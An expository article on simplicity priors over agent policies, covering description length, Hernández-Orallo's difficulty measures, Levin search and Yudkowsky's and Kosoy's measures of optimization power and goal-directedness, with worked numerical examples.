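# Simplicity priors over agent policies and how description length relates to reward

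## Policies, rewards and description length

A simplicity prior over agent policies is a probability distribution over the rules that could control an agent. Each extra bit in a rule's shortest program halves the rule's weight, so simple rules get far more weight than complex ones. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and goals, use such priors to choose policies for testing a task and to measure how unusual an agent's success is. The mathematics comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

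### Agents, environments and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write this history as o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. A policy, π, is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, and Legg and Hutter even allow the agent to be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Since only the rule matters here, "agent" and "policy" mean the same thing.

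The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the history and returns the next observation and reward. It also sets the goal, because it determines what earns reward. A task is an environment that someone uses for testing.

To compare policies, a tester needs one number for each. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) uses an aggregated reward, which is any function that combines the rewards of the first t steps into a single number, such as their average. For a fixed environment and t, R(π) denotes the aggregated reward of policy π. The choice of t can change the ranking. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

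As a running example, suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at each step and shows the agent a 0 or a 1. The agent then chooses action 0 or 1 and earns a reward of 1 if the action matches the observation and 0 otherwise. A policy that copies the observation earns an average of 1 per step, one that always chooses 0 earns about 0.5, and one that chooses the opposite of the observation earns 0.

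None of these policies needs a memory, but in many tasks a memory helps the agent earn more reward. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of tosses and one head in 32%. An agent whose policy counts past results can discover this and change its guess. That policy requires a longer program than "always guess one", and with fair coins it earns no more reward.

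### Description length

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. Most long strings have a K close to their own length because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. For a policy π, K(π) is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

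K measures the complexity of the policy, not of the actions it produces. In the coin-copying task, the observations form a random sequence that no short program can reproduce. The copying policy's actions form the same sequence, so their complexity is high and grows with every step, but the policy itself can be written in a single line. Hernández-Orallo uses a case like this to argue that researchers studying difficulty should look at policies, because a task can have an easy solution even when the sequence of correct actions is complex.

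Description length depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is the invariance theorem, and it holds because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. Putting an interpreter for V in front of a shortest program for V gives a program for U, so switching from V to U lengthens the shortest description of any x by at most the length of the interpreter. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states more generally that some computable methods of decoding descriptions give the shortest lengths of all such methods, up to an additive constant, and that every universal machine is one of them. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the result independently between 1964 and 1966, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer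 Science?* (2008).

The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and he thought this was close enough to speak of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*. Test policies can be much smaller than that text. The programs in Hernández-Orallo's experiments have up to 20 instructions from a set of six, so they take at most about 52 bits before any compression. At that scale, the choice of machine can decide which policies count as simple.

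K is also incomputable. Any program for a policy gives an upper bound on its description length, but no general procedure can confirm that no shorter program exists, because it would have to determine which shorter programs halt. Researchers therefore approximate K. Hernández-Orallo first runs a simplifier that deletes redundant instructions, such as a step back through memory immediately followed by a step forward. He then compresses the program's text with a standard Lempel-Ziv compressor and uses the compressed length, minus that of an empty string, as K(π). The simplifier misses some equivalent shorter programs, so some of these lengths are too high.

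### The weight 2^(−K) and its origin

Description length can be converted into a probability. Suppose the reference machine reads random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the bits spell out a given program of length l is 2^(−l), so an object whose shortest program has K bits gets the weight 2^(−K) from that program. For these weights to work as probabilities, their sum must be at most 1. Kraft's inequality, a basic result about codes, guarantees this as long as no valid program is the beginning of another, and the definition of K that Legg and Hutter use includes that condition. If the sum is less than 1, dividing every weight by the sum gives a proper distribution.

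*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes this "universal distribution" as "a rigorous form of Occam's razor", the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. The word "universal" refers to a theorem. Take any distribution f whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, a class that includes every computable distribution. Then for every object x,

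2^(−K(x)) > 2^(−c) · f(x), where c equals K(f) plus a constant.

For example, if f has a 30-bit description, it assigns any object at most about a billion times the weight that the universal distribution does, ignoring the constant. An object that is likely under a simple distribution therefore cannot have a vanishing weight under the universal one.

Solomonoff arrived at these ideas through his main interest, inductive inference, which is the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from the part already seen. He needed an exact meaning for "simple", and *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) credits him with defining complexity by description length and proving its invariance for this purpose. Leonid Levin, whom Kolmogorov had told to read and cite Solomonoff's work, was put off by its style, including phrases such as "the author feels", and soon gave up.

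Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k fits it and gives 10 as the next number. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits it just as well and gives 58. A predictor that weights each rule by 2^(−K) favours 10, because the first rule has the shorter description.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his formula, which uses this weight for prediction, works for all computable probability distributions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that for a deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's description length. A poor choice of reference machine adds only a constant number of errors.

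### Weighting environments and weighting policies

Legg and Hutter carried the weight over from sequences to environments. They wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent, and they began from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. There are infinitely many computable environments, so a measure cannot treat them all equally. Their measure weights each one by its simplicity:

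Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent that keeps simple statistics on which actions have led to reward scores higher than one that acts at random, because it can exploit regularities in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in only one environment, which has a small weight, and fails almost everywhere else. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier and that no computer can run, scores highest. Υ is also incomputable, and Leike and Hutter later showed that its scores depend heavily on the reference machine.

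A simplicity prior over policies applies the same formula to the other party. In the notation of Hernández-Orallo, who proposes it for studying the difficulty of tasks,

w(π) = 2^(−K(π)) / Σ_π′ 2^(−K(π′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every policy in the population. One way to picture the difference is a large table with a row for each policy, a column for each environment, and a reward in each cell. Legg and Hutter put weights on the columns and add up the cells in one row, which gives a score for one agent across many worlds. A policy prior puts weights on the rows and looks down one column, which shows how one world treats many agents.

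The coin-copying task is a small example. Suppose the three policies make up the whole population and have the lengths shown here on some reference machine.

| Policy | K(π), bits | w(π) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 4 | 8/11 | about 0.5 |
| Copy the observation | 6 | 2/11 | 1 |
| Answer the opposite | 7 | 1/11 | 0 |

A tester who draws one policy from this prior gets "always answer 0" almost three times in four, although copying earns twice the reward. The weights don't depend on reward, so changing the task to reward the opposite answer would swap the last two rewards but leave every weight unchanged.

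Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity because an agent does not know which environment it is in, and Occam's razor is a way of guessing under that kind of ignorance. This reason does not apply to policies, because a tester who draws a policy knows exactly which program is running. Someone who accepts the simplicity prior over environments therefore still needs a separate argument for using one over policies.

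There is, all the same, a connection between the complexity of an environment and that of its best policies. Hernández-Orallo proves that in a computable, deterministic environment the simplest policy with the highest possible aggregated reward satisfies

K(π) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + a constant.

The proof builds such a policy from a program that contains a description of the environment, simulates every possible course of action up to step t, and picks one that earns the most reward. A simple environment therefore always has a simple best policy, as long as computing time is not counted. This condition matters in a game like chess, where the rules are short but working out the best move from them takes a huge amount of computation.

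A complex environment can have a simple optimal policy. Legg and Hutter describe an intricately structured environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal there, including one that does nothing. The complexity of an environment is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

### Three uses of a policy prior

The first use of the prior is to estimate how difficult a task is. A tester draws policies from the prior, runs each one in the environment and looks at the rewards. If simple policies often do well, the task is easy. Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty as the logarithm of the number of draws needed for an even chance of finding a policy close to the best.

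A simplicity prior can also be used to measure how rare an agent's success is. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky takes the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved, and expresses that share in bits, so 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. He adds that plans can be scored the same way, by how improbable their expected utility is under some measure over all possible plans. A simplicity prior over policies can serve as that measure. In the table above, the chance of drawing a policy at least as good as copying is 2/11, so copying scores about 2.5 bits. If all three policies had equal weight, it would score about 1.6. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, uses a prior of this kind in one of the measures of agency she proposes in *The Learning-Theoretic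 Agenda* (2023).

A policy prior can also set the order of a search for a good policy, starting with the shortest programs. Hernández-Orallo calls this Levin search and includes it among four ways of running a population of policies through a task. In his version the environment is not reset between policies, so an early policy can leave it in a worse state for later ones.

All three uses require the tester to weight each policy before seeing how well it does. In the copying task, the policy with the most weight is mediocre. This is a defect if the weights should reflect which policies are likely to succeed, but not if they only provide a fixed scale for comparing tasks or agents. Writers on policy priors disagree about which purpose the prior serves, and so about whether using it is justified only if simple policies generally earn more reward.

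## The case for drawing test policies by simplicity

Test designers need to know how difficult each task is, preferably before using the test. Psychologists usually measure this by giving the task to people and counting how many succeed. The result depends on which people took part, and the usual way to measure their ability is another test, so the method is partly circular. Hernández-Orallo wanted a measure that comes from the task itself and works for people, animals and machines. His 2013 preprint starts from the maxim that an environment is easy if many simple policies achieve good results in it, and difficult otherwise. This approach replaces the people with programs drawn from a simplicity prior. The journal version, *On environment difficulty and discriminating power* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), adds a second worked problem, in which agents can become predators or prey.

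### Why he measures policies

An early version of the idea is the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. The test-taker sees the start of a series of letters and has to give the next one. After a, d, g, j comes m. After a, a, z, c, y, e, x comes g, because the series interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. Hernández-Orallo rated each series by the length of the simplest program that generates it, with an allowance for running time. The first series is rated 9 and the second 12. Hernández-Orallo's *C-tests revisited* (2015) reports that in preliminary experiments people did worse on series with higher ratings, and that their results correlated with their IQ scores.

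In a letter series, the problem and its solution are both the program that generates the letters. In an interactive task they differ, so a tester has to choose whether to measure the complexity of the environment, the sequence of correct actions, or the policy that produces those actions.

The environment gives only a loose upper limit. Hernández-Orallo's environments had hundreds of lines of code, and he doubted that anyone could compress one below a few thousand bits. The policies he ran in them took about 50 bits at most. Measuring only the part that varied between these environments would not have helped, because 8 bits are enough to distinguish all 256 variants.

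Action sequences can be complex even when the policy is simple, as in the coin-copying task. Two agents can also perform the same actions for very different reasons. One might copy each observation as it arrives, while the other plays back a stored list that happens to match the coin. The second agent's program has to contain the whole list.

A tester could also skip policies and let an agent act at random. When Hernández-Orallo tried this, the rewards bunched in the middle and showed little about how the task worked.

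Hernández-Orallo considers the length of the shortest policy that earns the maximum reward too fragile a measure of a task's difficulty. In his illustration, the best policy has 30 bits and earns 10.8, but a 14-bit policy earns almost as much. A rating of 30 would greatly overstate the difficulty for anyone content with slightly less than the maximum. In practice, a tester also sees only a sample of policies, and finding one new policy can change the rating. The rating for one of his environments rose from 7 to 15 when he enlarged the sample from 1,900 policies to 9,500.

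### From a prior to a difficulty

His alternative is to ask how many policies a tester must draw to find a good one. The population of policies is Ω, and each policy has a weight w(π), which he describes as the probability of "finding, using or exploring" it. The tester draws N policies according to these weights, runs them all and keeps the highest reward. The sample succeeds if that reward is at least

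R_mean + (1 − γ) · (R_max − R_mean)

where R_max is the highest reward in the population, R_mean is the plain average, and γ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the maximum will do, and with γ = 1 an average result is enough. If the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, a tolerance of 0.2 puts the threshold at 0.9.

N(γ) is the smallest sample size that succeeds with a probability of at least one half, and the difficulty is its logarithm:

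D(γ) = log₂ N(γ)

Each doubling of the number of draws adds 1 to the difficulty. The definition works with any weights, and simplicity affects the difficulty only once Hernández-Orallo sets w(π) proportional to 2^(−K(π)).

The three-policy population from the coin-copying task shows how this works. Copying has a weight of 2/11 and is the only policy that reaches 0.9. Suppose the tester puts each policy back before drawing the next. The chance that N draws all miss the copying policy is (9/11)^N, which first drops below one half at N = 4, so the difficulty is 2. Now reverse the task and reward the opposite answer. The only good policy then has a weight of 1/11, the tester needs 8 draws, and the difficulty is 3. The two tasks are mirror images of each other. The second gets the higher rating only because, on this particular reference machine, the program for giving the opposite answer is one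 bit longer than the program for copying. (Hernández-Orallo draws without putting policies back, which makes a noticeable difference only in a population as small as this.)

### The bound on the number of draws

The simplicity prior ties difficulty to description length through a short proof. Let π* be the shortest policy that earns the maximum reward, and let Z be the sum of 2^(−K(π)) over the whole population. The chance of drawing π* on any one draw is

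p = 2^(−K(π*)) / Z

The chance that N draws include π* is at least 1 − (1 − p)^N. It is exactly that if the tester puts policies back, and higher otherwise. Setting it equal to one half gives

N = −1 / log₂(1 − p)

For any p between 0 and 1, −log₂(1 − p) is at least p, so this N is at most 1/p. For zero tolerance, therefore,

N ≤ 2^(K(π*)) · Z

If the best policy is 10 bits long and Z = 1, then p is 1/1,024 and the tester needs at most 1,024 draws. The exact number with replacement is 710, which makes the difficulty about 9.5. If Z is one half, every weight doubles and the bound falls to 512. Z is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so the difficulty of reaching the maximum never exceeds the length of the shortest policy that reaches it.

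The number of draws needed can be far lower. If the policies that clear the threshold have a total weight of W, the tester needs about 0.69/W draws, however that weight is divided among them. Suppose a task has 64 good policies of 12 bits each, and again Z = 1. Their total weight is 1/64, so 45 draws are enough, compared with 710 for the task with a single good policy of 10 bits. Difficulty in this sense depends on the number of good policies as well as their length, as the maxim requires.

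### Response curves

Difficulty falls, or at least never rises, as the tolerance grows. Hernández-Orallo inverts this relation to obtain what he calls an environment response curve. For each effort θ, he takes the tolerance γ whose difficulty is θ and converts it back into a reward:

ℜ(θ) = R_mean + (1 − γ) · (R_max − R_mean)

The curve shows the reward that someone has an even chance of reaching with 2^θ draws. In the example with the 14-bit and 30-bit policies, about 16,000 draws are enough to get close to the maximum reward, but reaching it might take up to a billion. The task separates searchers well over the range of effort where the curve is steep. Extra effort brings no extra reward where the curve is flat.

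He also runs the procedure for the lowest rewards and plots the result at negative values of θ. An agent that scores far below average has either been unlucky or tried to lose. This half of the plot is also the curve for the opposite task, in which every reward changes sign.

Psychometricians draw similar curves from people's results, with ability on the horizontal axis, and Hernández-Orallo also calls θ an ability. This treats an able agent as one that has tried many policies, which is a strong assumption. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020) later adapted measures of difficulty and discrimination for AI benchmarks from psychometric models.

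### Is the prior "a very reasonable choice"?

Hernández-Orallo calls the simplicity prior "a very reasonable choice." One of his reasons is that a set of policies can be infinite, and no uniform distribution exists on an infinite list, because equal weights would sum to zero or infinity instead of one.

This is correct, but it excludes only one of the alternatives. A tester could list the policies in any order and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Any distribution over infinitely many policies must give tiny weights to nearly all of them, including nearly all the long ones, but it does not follow that the weight should halve with each extra bit. The problem also does not arise in a finite population. Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 programs for his own experiments and gave each size from 1 to 20 instructions an equal share. His threshold requires a finite population,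 because R_mean is a plain average over all policies, and an infinite set has no such average.

He also argues that any feasible sampling method will build short programs before long ones. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so a search that began with them would never reach any others. Fewer than 2,048 programs have 10 bits or less, so trying programs in order of length takes roughly as many attempts to reach a 10-bit policy as drawing from the simplicity prior. He therefore treats sampling from the prior and searching in order of length as nearly the same thing.

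#### Levin search

Some programs never stop, so a search that tries programs in order of length can get stuck. Levin published a remedy in 1973. His search runs in phases. In phase i, each program of length l, up to i bits, may run for 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 5-bit program gets 32,768 steps, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 and a 20-bit program gets one. If no program succeeds, the next phase starts again with twice as many steps for each.

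By Kraft's inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, so all the phases up to k together take fewer than 2^(k+1). Suppose a successful program has L bits and needs W steps to run and check. It gets enough time in phase

k = L + log₂ W

rounded up if necessary. With L = 10 and W = 1,024, k is 20, and the whole search takes at most about two million steps. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, gives this bound and uses it as the basis of a new definition of difficulty.

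The bound also explains why people call Levin search optimal. If another method of solving a class of problems can be written as a program of L bits, Levin search will eventually run that program too, so it takes at most about 2^(L+1) times as long, however large the problems become. For a 200-bit program this constant factor is about 10⁶⁰, and Hernández-Orallo accepts that searching a space of 200-bit policies without prior knowledge is hardly practical. Computer scientists can ignore a constant factor when problems grow without limit, but a test uses tasks of a fixed size, for which the constant can account for most of the running time.

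Drawing policies from the simplicity prior has a similar guarantee, which follows from the theorem that makes the distribution universal. Suppose some other computable distribution f finds a good policy in about N draws. The simplicity prior then needs at most about 2^c times as many, where c is K(f) plus a constant, so the difficulty rises by no more than c bits. This is a better reason for using the prior than the lack of a uniform distribution, because it limits the loss even when a tester doesn't know which way of choosing policies suits the task. But the loss can also be large here, since a distribution with a 100-bit description could find a good policy up to about 10³⁰ times faster.

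#### Where reward comes in

None of these arguments depends on short policies earning more than long ones. Hernández-Orallo expects no overall correlation between description length and reward in a balanced environment, where random actions earn zero on average. In his illustration, the average reward is the same at every length, but the spread grows with length, so the best 30-bit policies do better than the best 5-bit ones.

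The arguments assume that the searcher ignores reward until a policy passes, which Hernández-Orallo himself calls "highly debatable". An agent that earns a high reward with a policy will usually modify that policy instead of starting over. He imagines a map of all policies in which neighbours differ by one bit, and a searcher who moves from each policy to a better neighbour. Difficulty would then depend on whether a path of steady improvement leads to a good policy, and two tasks with equally short solutions could differ greatly in difficulty.

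He did not adopt this as his measure because the map would depend on the language used to write the policies, and there are infinitely many ways to search it. He says that averaging over all of them would be infeasible to compute and might amount to something like Levin search anyway. He uses blind search as a neutral baseline and suggests that researchers interested in a particular learning method or a natural population of agents change the weights accordingly.

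His phrase "finding, using or exploring" a policy therefore covers two different things. The prior is a sensible model of finding and exploring by someone who starts with no information and tries short programs first. But people have mostly kept the policies they use because those policies worked, and he offers no argument that such policies follow the same distribution.

The prior is also better suited to counting the draws needed to find a good policy than to averaging reward over all policies. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) considers rating a task by the average reward of all policies, weighted by 2^(−K), but rejects this because the few shortest programs would dominate the result. In the coin-copying population this average is 0.55, and in the reversed task it is 0.45. Both are close to the 0.5 that "always answer 0" earns, and neither shows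 that a perfect policy exists. Counting draws avoids this problem because a mediocre policy with a large weight delays the search but does not lower the best result found.

### Difficulty as the cost of a search

In this later work Hernández-Orallo removed the random draws and made search part of the definition. All results now lie between 0 and 1. A policy is acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance, and the difficulty of a task is the length of its shortest acceptable policy:

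ħ(μ) = min { L(π) : expected result of π in μ ≥ 1 − ε }

If a policy is acceptable in a task, the task's difficulty is at most L(π), the length of the policy's program. An agent with an 80-bit program therefore fails every task with a difficulty above 80. Because an agent's success rate is zero at every difficulty above its program's length, a tester can add up its success rates over all levels of difficulty and get a finite total without deciding how much weight each level deserves.

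Finding the shortest acceptable policy can take a great deal of computation. Hernández-Orallo quotes Legg and Veness, who point out that the C-test required running more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. He replies that test designers can do this work once, in advance, and that a few tasks of known difficulty are better than thousands of uninformative ones.

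The new definition also drops the word "many" from the maxim. Compare again the task with one good policy of 10 bits and the task with 64 good policies of 12 bits. Their difficulties are now 10 and 12, whereas under random sampling the second task was much the easier. The 2014 note contains a variant that takes every acceptable policy into account:

ħ(μ) = −½ · log₂ Σ 2^(−2L(π))

where the sum runs over the acceptable policies. This gives 10 for the first task and 9 for the second, which restores the order. In this formula each extra bit divides a policy's weight by four instead of two. Hernández-Orallo chose the steeper rate so that every agent would still fail all tasks above some level of difficulty, and this shows how far the rate depends on what the tester wants from the measure.

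Hernández-Orallo nevertheless kept the simpler definition. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* he concedes that combining many policies would be more robust but says it would complicate the mathematics. In a footnote to *Stochastic Tasks* (2015), a conference paper on the same theory, he adds that the shortest policies hold a large part of a universal distribution's weight anyway.

#### Counting computing time

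A short program can be very slow, so he adds the logarithm of S, the expected number of computing steps per trial:

difficulty = min over acceptable policies of [ L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) ]

The formula comes from Levin search. Finding a policy of L bits means trying about 2^L programs. Running each for S steps takes 2^L · S steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is L + log₂ S. Difficulty is then the logarithm of the computation required, so adding one bit to the program increases difficulty as much as doubling the running time.

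His main example is a task that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The subject sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. In his version, each panel is a grid of 16 cells with between 1 and 16 dots, and the dots vary in size, so the panel with fewer dots is not always the one with less black area. A program could recognise and count the dots, but he tested policies that pick random points on each panel, work out what share land on black, and choose the panel with the smaller share. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling.

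| Points per panel | Average score | Acceptable at ε = 0.2 | Acceptable at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8675 | yes | yes |
| 50 | 0.8495 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.746 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0.575 | no | no |

Many animal studies treat a success rate of 80% as mastery, which corresponds to a tolerance of 0.2. By that standard, 50 points are enough. The four programs differ only in one number, so their lengths are almost equal, and a measure based on length alone gives no reason to prefer 50 points to 100 or a million. If the measure also includes computing time, halving the number of points saves up to one bit, and the best policy uses just enough points to pass.

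None of these policies counts anything, so the calculation shows that the task, at this tolerance, does not test whether an animal can count. At a tolerance of 0.5 it does not even test vision, because always choosing the left panel is right half the time. The difficulty of a task is the complexity of the simplest policy that reaches the required score, and that policy may not use the skill the designer meant to test.

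#### Counting the cost of checking

Levin search assumes that one run is enough to check a program. If the task or the policy involves chance, a good policy can fail a trial and a bad one can pass. Hernández-Orallo therefore estimates how many trials it takes to confirm with a given confidence that a policy is acceptable:

B = z² · σ² / m²

Here σ² is the variance of the policy's results, m is the margin by which its average exceeds the threshold, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The difficulty becomes L + log₂ S + log₂ B, minimised over policies as before.

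He gives the example of a 10-bit policy that takes 200 steps per trial, with a threshold of 0.5. If the policy scores 1 every time, four trials are enough to confirm it and the difficulty is 19.6. If it scores 0.51 every time, confirming it takes 93 trials and the difficulty is 24.2. He starts each estimate with two invented results, 0 and 1, so even a policy with constant results takes several trials to confirm. The program has the same length and speed in both cases, so the second search takes about 23 times as much computation only because the policy's reward is so close to the threshold.

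#### Policies that learn

The 2015 papers also partly answer the objection that a real searcher would use what it observes. A policy with memory can itself be a learning method, so Levin search over such policies becomes a search over ways of searching. One of Hernández-Orallo's tasks is to output a long fixed text, which the agent gets to see after each attempt. An agent without memory needs a program that contains the text in compressed form, while an agent that remembers earlier attempts needs only a short program that copies the text it was shown. Memory therefore makes a hard task easy, and a blind search for programs that print the text would miss the easy solution.

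Allowing this creates a new problem if the number of trials is unlimited. A program could list all possible policies, try each one for as many trials as necessary, and use the best one from then on. Over infinitely many trials the early failures stop affecting its average, so it is acceptable in every task that has an acceptable policy. If difficulty is measured by length alone, the difficulty of such tasks can never exceed the length of this one program. Adding the computing time per trial does not solve the problem, because the time spent on the initial search also averages out to zero. Hernández-Orallo therefore first limits the number of trials, so that time spent searching counts against a policy. In his final version, the number depends on how many trials it takes to confirm that the policy is acceptable.

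## The case for measuring an agent against simple policies

Kosoy draws policies from a simplicity prior, as Hernández-Orallo does, but uses them to learn about an agent rather than a task. She asks how likely a policy drawn this way is to do as well as the agent at some goal. If that is very unlikely, luck is a poor explanation of the agent's success, and it is more reasonable to describe the agent as pursuing that goal.

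### Counting success in bits

Suppose the agent follows policy π, and U is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events according to how well it serves a goal. The agent's score is

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(π′) ≥ U(π) ]

Here π′ is a policy drawn from the prior, and U(π) is the expected utility of π. The worst possible policy scores 0, because every draw does at least as well. *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out what its user wants, describes the probability as the chance of drawing a worse policy, but its formula gives the chance of drawing one that does at least as well.

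This score nearly equals difficulty by sampling. If the matching policies have a small total weight W, the agent scores log₂(1/W), and the difficulty of reaching its reward is about half a bit lower.

Kosoy notes that for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs about the environment, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies in place of outcomes. In his essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests counting the outcomes when there are finitely many, which amounts to a uniform baseline.

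A commenter on the essay compared how counting scores two tasks. The first is to output 10 million bits with no two neighbouring bits different, and the second is to output 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so completing it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, even though a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings satisfy the second, so composing the song counts for less. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone who tried random strings and learned only whether each one passed. It looks trivial to a person because the program that solves it comes very early in an ordering of possible programs. A simplicity prior over policies builds this ordering into the baseline, so the first task scores perhaps 20 or 30 bits.

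*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, calls the baseline a default distribution, meaning what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. One reader objected that choosing this distribution is the entire problem. Tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but the measure reflects this only if the default distribution already does. Kosoy's score avoids part of the difficulty because every policy drawn for comparison faces the same environment as the agent, so a desert makes tacos rare for all of them. Someone must still choose how to weight the policies. Her formula accepts any weights, and she says it makes sense to use a simplicity prior.

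The review also points out that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the size of the differences between outcomes. Coming second out of three counts the same whether the second outcome is almost as good as the first or almost as bad as the third. Kosoy's score also ignores these differences, since it uses expected utility only to rank policies. An agent with an expected utility of 0.99 can score far below one with an expected utility of 1 if many simple policies fall between them.

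A high score also doesn't by itself make it probable that the agent is optimizing. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the measure to a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by luck alone. Suppose that any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though luck would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. To judge whether the agent is optimizing, one also needs to know how well a real optimizer would probably do.

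### Why a uniform baseline fails

Anything looks successful by some standard. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. To exclude such goals, Kosoy's proposal subtracts the description length of the goal:

net score = g(π | U) − K(U)

It also uses the net score to infer an agent's goal. The probability that the agent has goal U is proportional to 2 to the power of U's net score, so a 10-bit lead makes one goal 1,024 times as probable as another.

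Whether the subtraction works depends on the prior over policies. Suppose an agent has a 1,000-bit policy and acts 10,000 times, choosing one of four options each time. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the environment always responds in the same way, so that the agent's behaviour is just a list of 10,000 choices. A uniform prior gives each list a probability of

4^(−10,000) = 2^(−20,000)

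A contrived goal could assign a utility of 1 to copying the agent exactly and 0 to anything else. Describing it takes about 1,000 bits, which covers the agent's program and a short instruction to compare. The behaviour is 20,000 bits rare, so subtracting the description length gives a net score of about +19,000.

Suppose the agent's real goal takes 100 bits to describe, and one list in 2^5,000 serves that goal at least as well as the agent's own list. The real goal then has a net score of +4,900. By the formula above, the contrived goal is 2^14,100 times as probable as the real one.

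Under the simplicity prior, the agent's own policy has a weight of at least 2^(−1,000). A policy drawn at random from the prior therefore does as well as the agent with at least that probability, whatever the goal, so the agent's success is at most 1,000 bits rare. The contrived goal still takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so its net score is at most about zero. If the policies that serve the real goal as well as the agent does have a total weight of 2^(−900), the real goal still has a net score of +800.

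The table adds two agents, one that follows a list of choices with no pattern and one that has jammed and always takes the first option. The table omits small constants.

| Agent | Goal | K(U), bits | Net score, uniform prior | Net score, simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-bit policy | Copy the agent | 1,000 | +19,000 | at most 0 |
| 1,000-bit policy | The real goal | 100 | +4,900 | +800 |
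| Patternless list | Copy the agent | 20,000 | 0 | at most 0 |
| Jammed machine | Copy the agent | 10 | +19,990 | at most 0 |

With a uniform prior, the jammed machine counts as the most impressive agent of the three. Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of reading, arguing that we don't need to attribute a desire for heads to a coin that always comes up heads.

The example of the patternless list shows a mistake in a forum discussion of the proposal. One participant argued that a uniform prior favours the copying goal if the agent takes more actions than there are bits in a description of its brain. Another replied that this condition might be unnecessary. They reasoned that each action added to the goal lengthens its description by 1 and divides the chance of a match by N, the number of options, so the net score grows without limit whenever N is more than 2. But K is measured in bits,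 and specifying one of N options takes log₂ N bits, so each added action increases the description length and the rarity of a match by the same amount. With four options, both increase by two bits. The copying goal gains an advantage only when a program is shorter than the behaviour it generates, as when 1,000 bits of program produce 20,000 bits of choices. Some condition like the first participant's is therefore necessary, though the reply was right that a simplicity prior solves the problem.

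### When the goal is unknown

Kosoy also defines a measure that starts from the policy alone, which she calls goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

for every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π. The middle term measures how far the beliefs depart from ζ₀, Solomonoff's universal prior over environments. It acts as a price for complicated beliefs, and it also rules out beliefs that dogmatically exclude possibilities. If the goal takes 100 bits, the beliefs cost 50 and the shortest policy that matches the agent has 900, then g is at least 750.

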